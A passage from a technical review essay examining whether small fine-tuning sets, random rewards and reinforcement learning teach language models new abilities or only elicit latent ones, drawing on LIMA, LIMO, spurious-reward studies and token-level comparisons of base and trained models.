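3. So the model already had the abilities that its answers display, and fine-tuning only brought them out.

They never state outright that a thousand examples can teach only a little, but the argument fails without it.

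The 1,000 examples were enough to match DaVinci003 but not GPT-4, so whether they were "enough" depends on the standard of success. The paper's conclusion about knowledge and capabilities also assumes that people's preferences reveal those abilities, and the paper contains no test with known correct answers.

It is plausible that a thousand examples can teach a model only a little factual knowledge. LIMA could give a recipe for shakshuka with quantities and cooking times, and its 750,000 fine-tuning tokens have no room for every dish a user might name. But a short text can teach a method that applies to thousands of cases. The work that Zhou and colleagues cite for their corollary makes this distinction between facts and methods.

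Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, fine-tuned four sizes of the T5 model, from 77 million to 3 billion parameters, on 32 to 2,048 examples of twelve tasks. Unlike the LIMA team, they scored the models against correct answers. Omer Levy is the last-named author of both papers.

More examples barely helped on trivia questions with no supporting text. On the TriviaQA benchmark, going from 32 examples to 2,048 changed the score by less than two points, while going from the 250-million-parameter model to the 800-million-parameter model roughly doubled it. More examples helped much more when the task supplied a passage or a list of options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, the 800-million-parameter model scored 65.0% with 32 examples and 85.4% with 2,048. GPT-3, which has over 200 times as many parameters,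 scored 77.5% with examples in its prompt.

When Kirstain and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions, most of the benefit of extra training examples disappeared. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Micronesia without options has to know that it is Palikir. Given a list that also includes Rome, Tokyo and Yaren, it can rule out the two famous capitals and guess between the others. They hypothesize that a model can learn answering strategies such as elimination from a small or medium-sized training set, but not new facts, unless the test repeats facts from the training examples.

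This supports the part of the 2023 hypothesis about knowledge, but gives much less support to the part about capabilities, because on their account the model learns a strategy from the examples, which is more than a tone of voice. Scores were also still rising at 2,048 examples on BoolQ and most of the other tasks that supplied a passage or options. The corollary draws on their finding that small sets of examples can improve performance a lot, which is true whether the model is learning something or already knew it.

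Zhou and colleagues therefore inferred by elimination that the abilities were already there, but they did not check this by measuring the base model. The five competitors did not include LLaMa 65B with a suitable prompt and no fine-tuning.

Later results with LIMA's data show that the base model matters. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on the same LIMA examples and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which GPT-4 judges responses and GPT-4 Turbo scores 50%. Llama-2-7B scored 2.7%, Llama-2-13B 5.6% and Mistral-7B 6.8%. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 1,000 long Alpaca responses that GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewritten in a better style, and it scored 6.0%. Better examples therefore raised the score about as much as a better base model did, at least with a judge that responds to style.

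### Preferences and correct answers

*LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) repeated the LIMA recipe on two other base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B. It compared LIMA's 1,000 examples with two instruction sets of more than 56,000 examples each, made up largely of short questions and answers. GPT-4 as judge preferred the models trained on LIMA's data, but the models trained on the larger sets did better on a collection of 34 standard benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension.

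Jha and colleagues suspected that the small set fell short because its long, open-ended answers were poor preparation for short test questions, rather than because it had too few examples. They therefore drew random subsets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples from the large sets. Models trained on these subsets matched those trained on the full sets on the benchmarks but did badly with GPT-4 as judge. Training on a mixture of 1,000 examples from each kind of data gave good results on both. The corollary about small training sets thus held up outside chat, provided the examples resembled the test, a condition that could not have been seen from preference scores alone.

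Zhao and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with a version fine-tuned on LIMA's data, a comparison missing from the LIMA paper. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.1% to 55.9% after fine-tuning. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, rose only from 46.6% to 46.7%, as one would expect if fine-tuning adds no knowledge. Most of the gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, where the score rose from 39.0% to 48.5%. Zhao and colleagues assume that all their fine-tuned models have the same factual knowledge and attribute the differences between them to how well each learned to do the task.

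Multiple-choice questions, however, give a model little chance to show a new skill. The researchers left the GSM8K mathematics problems out of the comparison because all of their models did so poorly on them. When Raghavendra and colleagues later tested models on mathematics, those fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of the task itself did far better than those fine-tuned on LIMA's data.

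## Small training sets and weak rewards in reasoning training

Two years after LIMA, several research groups applied the small-data argument to competition mathematics, where answers are right or wrong and don't depend on a judge's taste. Some fine-tuned a model on a few hundred worked solutions. Others used reinforcement learning with a single training problem or random rewards. Many models improved a great deal, and the researchers usually concluded that the models had already gained the ability in pretraining.

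### LIMO and s1

In February 2025, Ye and colleagues hypothesized that a few hundred examples are enough for a task of any difficulty under two conditions. The model's weights must already contain the knowledge the task requires, and the example solutions must break hard problems into detailed logical steps.

To build a training set, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. From the rest, they kept problems that much stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1, often got wrong, which left 817. People wrote some of the solutions, and others came from DeepSeek-R1 and similar models. The researchers preferred solutions with more detail at the difficult steps and repeated checks of the results.

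They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already post-trained, on the 817 examples. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on two much larger sets, and fine-tuned an older Qwen model on the same 817 examples.

| Starting model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100,000 from NuminaMath | 6.5% | 59.2% |
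| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 114,000 from OpenThoughts | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 817 (LIMO) | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | 817 (LIMO) | 10.0% | 60.4% |

On AIME 2024, the starting model solved about 5 of the 30 problems and LIMO solved about 17. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain all of this improvement. On a benchmark that Ye and colleagues built from a 2024 Chinese high-school competition, the score rose from 27.3% to 75.4%, although the training set contained no problems in Chinese.

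Training on 100,000 NuminaMath examples made the model much worse, which Ye and colleagues attribute to uncurated solutions. Training on OpenThoughts, which contains solutions DeepSeek-R1 wrote, brought the model within seven points of LIMO on AIME 2024, the hardest test. On that test, the kind of solution seems to have mattered far more than the number of examples.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a similar recipe in *s1*, fine-tuning the same Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with chains of thought from one of Google's Gemini models. With a decoding rule that could make it keep reasoning when it was about to stop, their model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 93.0% on MATH500.

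### What a few hundred solutions can teach

Ye and colleagues take Qwen1.5's poor result as support for their first premise. Qwen1.5 has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5, and they credit the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. But the two models also differ in their post-training, and the final scores include any lead Qwen2.5 had before training on the 817 examples. Even a comparison without these problems would fit equally well with the view that the examples taught the model, because a student who knows more algebra also learns more from worked solutions.

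The 817 examples may also contain far more text than LIMA's 1,000. Ye and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, so the examples could total as many as 13 million tokens, compared with about 750,000 for LIMA.

Many of those tokens came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that had been through large-scale reinforcement learning. Its solutions show habits it learned there, such as stopping to verify a step, so fine-tuning on them is distillation. The small size of the set shows how little data a student model needs to pick up these habits, but it doesn't show that the student already had them.

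Two experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the content of the examples matters. In one, they trained on 500 problems whose solutions they had sorted into five levels of quality. The best solutions led to scores about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than the worst. In the other, DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions and only the problems changed. Training on 500 past AIME problems gave 51.5% on AIME 2024, and the choice of problems alone accounted for a 16-point improvement. If the examples were merely a signal to think for longer, easy problems should have worked nearly as well. But harder problems also come with longer solutions, so the experiment doesn't quite rule out that explanation.

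It is similarly hard to say what was "already in the base model". According to *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba pretrained its general Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens and the specialised Qwen2.5-Math models on a further trillion tokens of mathematics. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-Math (2024) describes using an earlier Qwen model to generate large amounts of mathematical data for this further pretraining. A base model trained on huge numbers of model-written solutions has already had something close to supervised fine-tuning. When a few more solutions then make it reason well, pretraining gets the credit only because the developers counted the earlier training on solutions as pretraining.

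### One training problem

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this difficulty, because the model trains on text it has written itself. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Its score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on a set of about 1,200 problems that included this one gave the same score.

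Wang and colleagues count only 8.6 of the 37.6 points as improvement beyond format correction, which leaves about 29 points for the model learning to present its answers properly. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, with 7.0 points of that gain beyond format correction. The 2023 hypothesis describes the larger part of the improvement almost exactly.

The remaining points are harder to classify. One problem can't contain much mathematics, and the model trains only on attempts it wrote itself, so the result is better evidence for latent ability than LIMO's, at least for this model.

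### Rewards that carry no information

The most surprising results came from rewards with little or no connection to correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
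| The answer the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model was likely to give | 24.1 |
| Chance, with each attempt having a 50% probability of a reward | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the box that the instructions asked for | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so any improvement from training on it must have come from the model itself or from the wording of the prompts. Shao and colleagues took their results as support for the claim, which Yue and colleagues had also made, that RLVR triggers reasoning abilities the base model already has. They limited this conclusion to the amounts of computation typical of open-source work.

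The proposed explanation centres on the model's habit of writing code as it reasons. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH500 contained Python code, although the model could not run code and wrote its own prediction of the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for answers in words alone. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, most of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from words to code.

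Prompting had much the same effect. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B also did worse with code than without, and nearly all of its gains from training came from switching from code to words. In both Qwen models, training shifted answers towards whichever method the model was already better at.

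Shao and colleagues attribute the drift under random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one round of training can change a token's probability. Typically, once the probability has risen or fallen by 20%, further pushes in that direction have no effect. Without this limit, the upward and downward pushes from random rewards should cancel out over many attempts. But a token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, because probabilities stop at 1, so clipping blocks only some of its downward pushes and none of its upward ones. Over many rounds, the model drifts towards what it already tended to write.

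When Shao and colleagues turned off clipping, neither code use nor accuracy rose over 650 steps. However, unclipped runs with other random seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse, so clipping may not fully explain the rise seen with clipping on.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesises instead that meaningless rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve answers it has memorised. Some evidence suggests that the test questions were in its pretraining data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Results on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' pretraining data, are also consistent with the memorisation hypothesis. On that test, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while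 the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead emphasises how good the model already is. A stronger model gives fewer wrong answers that a random reward could reinforce, so training with random rewards does it less harm. The paper also argues that its training problems don't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's. That eases concern about the training set but doesn't address whether the model memorised test questions. *Checking the Checkers* treats the dispute as open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

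A simpler objection is that the untrained model's starting score may have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning really improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat an untrained model given worked examples in its prompt. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to prompts. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the work on random rewards, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Training with random rewards had raised it by 21.4 points. Much of the apparent learning may therefore have been recovery from a default prompt that understated the model's ability.

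In the abstract of their revised February 2026 paper, Shao and colleagues warn that Qwen models trained with random rewards can make large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". They had seen little or no benefit from such rewards in Llama or in OLMo, the Allen Institute for AI's open models.

### Sorting the results by pass@k

These findings came mostly from Qwen models on mathematics. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked what makes that combination special. They suspected that the unusual methods work when the model can already do the task, and they measured that ability with pass@k.

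They trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics and logic puzzles. The logic tests included SynLogic, which has 35 types of synthetic puzzle, and KOR-Bench, which has five categories of reasoning problem that depend little on prior knowledge. Measured by pass@k, Qwen was strong on mathematics and Llama was weak. Both were strong on KOR-Bench's Counterfactual category and its Operation category, in which the model applies newly defined symbols, but weak on the other logic tests.

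Wu and colleagues used two KOR-Bench categories, Operation and Counterfactual, to separate ability from memory. They cut off each test question partway through and asked the model to complete it. Given the first 60%, Qwen completed 21.2% of the MATH500 questions word for word, but neither model did this for any Operation or Counterfactual question. If the unusual methods only exploited memorised tests, they should have failed on those two categories.

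On Operation, they worked for both models. The table gives scores after 300 steps of each kind of training. For the last column, the researchers picked one training problem at random.

| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Rewards for wrong answers | One problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 57.5% | 57.0% | 58.7% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 82.4% | 53.6% | 60.8% | 60.4% |
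| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 26.8% | 26.4% | 30.5% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 76.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 73.6% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

On SynLogic, training with correct rewards took Qwen from solving almost none of the puzzles to solving 42.6%, while training on one problem did not help. Wu and colleagues conclude that the unusual methods mainly elicit abilities the model already has, and that ordinary RLVR still works on tasks where there is little to elicit.

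They found the same division with two other methods. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model trains on the test questions and is rewarded for agreeing with its own most frequent answer. This raised Qwen's score by 21.3 points on MATH500 and by 0.3 on SynLogic. In another experiment, they trained the model only on penalties for its incorrect attempts. Qwen reached 68.7% on MATH500, close to the 71.0% it reached with both rewards and penalties. On SynLogic it stayed at 1.5%, whereas learning only from correct attempts took it to 24.8%. Penalties are enough when good solutions are already common, because removing the bad ones leaves them, but when good solutions are rare the model needs a reward for finding one.

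Wu and colleagues tested how training on a single problem can help, using three logic puzzles of different difficulty. In its first 16 attempts at each, Qwen solved the first puzzle five times, the second once, and the third never. Training on either of the first two quickly made the model reliable on that puzzle and raised its score on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types. Training on the third changed almost nothing in 300 steps, as expected, because the algorithm learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Yet in their main comparison, Wu and colleagues report a 42-point gain on Operation from a run on this third puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with a model that barely changed.

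There are other exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score on SynLogic by 8.7 points, although the researchers class that pair of model and task as weak. They also class Llama as weak at mathematics, but it gained 8.7 points on MATH500 from test-time reinforcement learning and only 6.1 from correct rewards on the ordinary training set. Before training, Qwen solved 45.2% of BBH, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, and a smaller share of MATH500, yet the researchers put BBH in the weak group. They give no numerical threshold for a strong pair, and two models are a small sample for establishing a rule.

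The 16.7-point gain that Wu and colleagues found for Qwen on MATH500 with random rewards is also puzzling, because Shao and colleagues had reported clear gains for this model only from the non-random rewards. Code can't explain the gain, since the share of answers containing code rose slightly during training and this model does better without code. The results evidently depend on details of the set-up that nobody has fully identified.

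### Putting the ability in first

If the difference between Qwen and Llama comes from pretraining, a Llama model should start to behave like a Qwen model after training on more mathematics. Rahman and colleagues tested this in 2026.

They first confirmed the contrast, using problems that each model could solve in between 1 and 15 of 16 attempts, so that none was out of reach. With only eight training problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach its maximum reward and gained 29.7 points on MATH500 in that time. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took only 55 steps but gained 10.8 points. When another model judged the reasoning behind the correct answers, it often rated Llama's steps as failing to support the conclusion, which suggests that Llama was memorising the answers.

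Rahman and colleagues also replaced a share of the correct answers in the answer key with the model's own most common mistakes. On mathematics and science, the Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers wrong, but Llama's results got worse at 50%. Qwen's results also got worse at 50% on graph problems, which are rarer in pretraining data, so its tolerance of bad rewards is limited to subjects that are common in that data.

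For the intervention, the researchers continued pretraining the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on about 52 billion tokens of mathematics. They then fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems, with either full chains of thought or only final solutions, and ran reinforcement learning in three difficult settings. One had eight training problems, in another 70% of the answers were wrong, and in the third the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers.

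The model with both the extra pretraining and the chains of thought did best in all three settings. Without the extra pretraining, chains of thought helped modestly with eight problems and majority voting, but not with the wrong answers. Extra pretraining followed by fine-tuning on final solutions failed with eight problems and majority voting, so more mathematical text was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning did not improve Meta's instruction-tuned version in any setting.

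This is good evidence that weak rewards work only on abilities that earlier training has put there. That earlier training is not always just pretraining, because here part of the ability that reinforcement learning brought out came from post-training. Supervised fine-tuning was necessary, and its chains of thought came from OpenThoughts, whose solutions were generated by DeepSeek-R1.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked how such abilities grew within one model, OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released copies of its weights from many points in training. Mao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on these copies with either correct or random rewards, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorised.

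Early in pretraining, after 34 billion tokens, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model started at 2.5%, and correct rewards raised its score by an average of 79.5 points, compared with 4.3 for random rewards. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training on selected, task-focused data, it started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by an average of 26.8 points. But this effect was unstable. Four of the eight runs produced almost all of the gain, and across twelve mid-training copies of the model, the average change from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points.

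Mao and colleagues then trained the last pretraining copy and the first mid-training copy on the same stored attempts with the same random rewards. When the attempts came from the mid-training copy, that copy gained 13.7 points on average and the pretraining copy gained 2.9. A model's response to random rewards therefore depends on more than the quality of the attempts, which is evidence that the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* is at least incomplete.

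They also replaced the questions in the training prompts with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. Choosing the best run by its test score uses the correct answers, so the averages are safer evidence than the maxima. Still, it is striking that training could help at all without a real problem or a meaningful reward. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned a better decoding strategy.

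Random rewards are a stricter test of latent ability than small training sets, because a stronger model's solution always contains something the student could copy. When a model improves with random rewards on questions it can't have memorised, as both models did on Operation, the ability must have been latent, even if training only fixed a poor choice of format or method. A failure to improve doesn't show that the ability is missing, because random rewards mostly strengthen what a model already does often, and a model may have an ability that it uses only once in a hundred attempts.

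So the cases that matter most to the dispute are those where correct rewards work and random ones do little, such as both models on SynLogic and OLMo at the end of pretraining. OLMo's 2.5% is based on one greedy answer per problem. Repeated sampling might have found correct answers to most of the problems or to hardly any. If it had found most, the 79.5-point gain would be elicitation. Mao and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

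## Comparing the model before and after training, token by token

A language model writes one token at a time, so researchers can find where training changed its answers by taking an answer from the trained model and checking, at each position, whether the base model would have chosen the same token. Scores before and after training measure only how much the model improved, not where in its answers the change occurred.

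### Ranking the tokens of a chatbot's answer

Lin and colleagues published this test in December 2023. They considered LIMA's small training set only indirect evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis and wanted something more direct. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The trained model answers a question by greedy decoding.
2. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and all the answer's earlier tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token.
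3. The researchers look up where the trained model's token ranks in the base model's list.

A position is unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower. A token ranked fourth or lower has a probability of at most 25%, because three others are at least as probable.

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7b with its chat version, which was trained with RLHF, on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and 92.2% were either unshifted or marginal, which leaves 7.8% shifted. They also compared Vicuna-7b, a supervised fine-tune of Llama-2, and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B with their base models. They reported that 5% to 7% of tokens were shifted across the three pairs, slightly below the 7.8% implied by their average for the first pair.

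The shifted tokens were mostly what Lin and colleagues call stylistic. "Thank" and "Hello" open a polite reply, "However" introduces a caveat, and "Rem" begins "Remember" in a closing reminder. Words of refusal such as "sorry" and "cannot" also shifted often. In one answer identifying a dog breed, almost all the tokens giving the name, Chihuahua, and the dog's weight and length were unshifted. The researchers concluded that alignment mainly teaches a model an assistant's language style, while the knowledge in its answers comes from the base model.

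The two models' predictions also grew more alike as an answer went on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat model's tokens had an average rank below five in the base model's predictions, and the probability the base model gave them kept rising.

In this test, the base model continues a good answer that another model wrote instead of writing its own, so at position 200 it has 199 tokens of that answer as context. Lin and colleagues see this as part of their finding, since the right opening seems to be enough to draw out the base model's knowledge. But a longer context makes almost any text easier to predict, so the gap between the two models' predictions could shrink even if training had changed much more than the opening.

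The percentages are also a poor measure of new knowledge. If a 500-token answer depends on one fact that the model learned in fine-tuning, that fact might account for a single shifted position, or 0.2% of the answer. Even a stylistic token can strongly affect the rest of a reply. For example, whether a reply begins with "sorry" largely determines whether the user gets any help.

### The perplexity of reasoning answers

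Yue and colleagues applied a related test to RLVR in April 2025. Instead of ranking each token, they measured how well the base model predicts a whole answer, using perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_m(Y \mid x) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} P_m(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $m$ is the model doing the predicting, $x$ the problem, $Y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. The formula multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, takes the $T$-th root to get a typical probability per token, and inverts it. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of 1. A perplexity of 2 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss.

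Yue and colleagues drew two problems at random from AIME 2024. They had Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it trained with RLVR each write 16 answers to each problem, then computed the base model's perplexity on all the answers. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, meaning they were about as predictable to the base model as the more predictable answers it writes itself. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the trained model's reasoning paths were already in the base model's distribution.

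Comparing with the base model's own answers has an advantage over ranking because it shows what perplexity is normal for this model on these problems. But the sample is only two problems, too few to represent even the 30 in that year's AIME. Yue and colleagues also describe no step that removed wrong answers, and an answer that goes wrong in a familiar way would have low perplexity too.

Perplexity is also an average over all the tokens, so a few very unlikely choices can disappear among hundreds of easy ones.

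### One answer and all the correct answers

Suppose a trained model writes a 500-token answer in which 7.8% of the positions, or 39, are shifted. If the base model gives each of those 39 tokens a 10% chance and every other token a 100% chance, its chance of writing this answer is $0.1^{39}$, or 1 in $10^{39}$. The base model would almost certainly not produce it in any feasible number of samples. Yet 92.2% of the tokens are among the base model's top three, and the answer's perplexity under the base model is only $10^{39/500}$, or about 1.2.

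Does this mean that the base model lacks the ability? The reply is that any particular long text is improbable. If an answer has 130 places where either of two wordings would do equally well, there are about $10^{39}$ versions of it. Each version has a chance of less than 1 in $10^{39}$, although the model writes one of them every time. The relevant quantity is the total chance of all the answers that the checker would accept:

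$$p(x) = \sum_{y\,:\,V(x,y)=1} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

A model's chance of success per attempt is the total probability it assigns to correct answers, and pass@k follows from it. Token ranks and perplexities describe individual answers, so neither gives this total.

Low perplexity doesn't show that the sum is large, either. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, any particular sequence of 100 tosses with 90 heads is more probable than any particular sequence with 60. But there are so few sequences with 90 or more heads that the chance of getting one is less than one in ten billion. Similarly, each of the trained model's answers could have low perplexity under the base model even if the base model very rarely produces answers of that kind. So Yue and colleagues' perplexity test can't replace their pass@k measurements, which count successes directly.

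The base model's chance of answering correctly depends on how many of the shifted tokens are necessary. If all 39 only affect wording, the base model can say the same thing in its own way without making the answer worse. But some may be decisions, such as choosing a method or stopping to check a step, where every alternative leads to a wrong answer. The base model then has to produce every one of those tokens, so their probabilities are multiplied together. The table assumes a 10% chance for each necessary token and no other obstacles.

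| Necessary tokens | Chance per attempt | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | ~100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 64% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 39 | 1 in $10^{39}$ | ~0% |

The arithmetic is crude, since a model can sometimes recover from a mistake, but it shows how quickly the answer changes with the number of necessary tokens. With two, RLVR would be making a rare success reliable, whereas with five, the trained model would solve problems that the base model almost never solves in 1,024 attempts, even though 99% of the tokens were the same.

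### Which tokens RLVR changes

Several groups have since compared base models with reasoning models in more detail. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of the base model Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics problems. They trained one by supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's chains of thought, and the other by reinforcement learning guided only by the correct answers.

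The base model scored 13.0% on AIME 2024, the fine-tuned copy 52.0% and the reinforcement learning copy 55.7%. On one short word problem, 390 tokens of the fine-tuned model's answer had changed rank, compared with 15 after reinforcement learning. Part of this gap may come from the length of the answers, because these are counts rather than shares. Huan and colleagues also counted any change of rank, whereas Lin and colleagues ignored changes within the top three. Even so, a 26-fold difference between two models with similar mathematics scores suggests that the number of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how much a model has improved.

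The kinds of token that shifted also differed. After reinforcement learning, the shifted tokens in mathematics were often logical words such as "But" and "So". The fine-tuned model also picked up words like "Hmm" and "Wait", which it used even when a user asked for a resignation email. It scored 42.3% on IFEval, down from the base model's 69.2%, while the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 70.0%.

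Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough comparison in *Sparse but Critical*, mainly on Qwen2.5-32B and two models that other researchers had trained from it with RLVR. One, SimpleRL, was trained with a fairly conservative form of GRPO. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant that has no penalty for moving away from the starting model and lets a token's probability rise further in each round. They compared the models' full probability distributions at each position using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and about 0.69 when they don't overlap.

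On answers to AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more positions. As with the chatbots, the changes were largest near the beginning of an answer, though individual answers also had large changes scattered throughout.

Meng and colleagues then looked only at positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1. Even there, the trained model's top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. They conclude that RLVR mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model.

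The tokens at strongly changed positions included common function words, reasoning terms, and fragments of equations. Numbers and operators rarely changed, which fits the idea that the base model can already do the calculations. But the word alone isn't enough to determine a token's role. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at these positions, yet the two models agreed at most of its occurrences.

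### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues let one model write an answer but replaced its token with the other model's wherever the two diverged strongly. The table shows how many tokens per answer they had to replace on AIME 2024 for the first model to roughly match the second's score.

| Model writing the answer | Source of the replacement tokens | Score alone | Tokens replaced | Score with replacements |
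|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 8.2% | 38 (3.9%) | over 25% |
| Base | DAPO | 8.2% | 280 (7.8%) | over 44% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 25.5% | 29 (5.0%) | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 44.8% | 173 (10.1%) | under 8.5% |

On AIME 2025, replacing an average of 13 of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's raised the score from 5.3% to over 14%, above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. In all these experiments, scores changed gradually as the number of allowed replacements grew, so no single token was responsible.

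This is much stronger evidence than a list of shifted words, because it shows that changing the tokens changes the result. The base model can clearly produce most of a correct solution. The replacements that ruined the trained models' answers are harder to interpret. Most looked reasonable to a reader, so the trained models may have failed partly because they had to continue text they wouldn't have written.

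Meng and colleagues infer that the base model could already reach the better lines of reasoning. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the trained model was consulted at every position and supplied the tokens that mattered. The base model could continue from those tokens but might not have chosen them itself, just as a student who solves a problem after 38 hints from a teacher might not have thought of the hints.

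In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replaced about 13% of the tokens from Qwen3-0.6B, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters, with tokens from a reasoning model with 8 billion. The small model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, while its own post-trained reasoning version scored 43.4%. The larger model's tokens therefore helped the small model more than its own post-training had, and some of that help was probably ability that the small model lacked. Though the paper did not set out to show it, this result suggests that changing a small number of tokens can transfer a lot of ability.

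Which tokens were replaced mattered a great deal. Replacing the 4% of tokens where the models disagreed most gave an average score of 29.1%, while replacing 25% at random gave 26.4% and replacing a block of 25% at the start of the answer gave 25.7%.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the base model wrote every token itself, but at some positions the researchers pushed its internal activity towards a particular reasoning behaviour. The reasoning model determined when to do this and which behaviour to choose. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours that its base version already has. Because the experiment imported no tokens, it is better evidence that the base model can carry out those behaviours, though the trained model still determined when to use them.

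### Style, decisions and rare tokens

The words that shift with training in reasoning models look much like those that shift in chatbots. *ReMiT* (2026), which compares how well a base model and its reinforcement learning version predict the same reference text, finds the largest differences at words such as "Therefore" and "So", at verbs such as "follow", and at "boxed", the command that marks a final answer. Lin and colleagues classed transitional words of this kind as stylistic.

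In a chain of thought, though, the same sort of word can start a new approach or begin a check. Shen and colleagues used a simple rule to sort tokens into planning and execution. Planning words made up 1.9% of all tokens in the base model's answers but 14.1% of the 1% of tokens where the two models disagreed most. Those disagreements were concentrated in the first fifth of an answer and tended to occur where the base model was uncertain. So after reasoning training, the shifted tokens often mark decisions, but some affect only wording or layout.

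*Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) offers a simple account of how such decisions raise a score. It treats solving a problem as choosing a reasoning pattern and then carrying it out:

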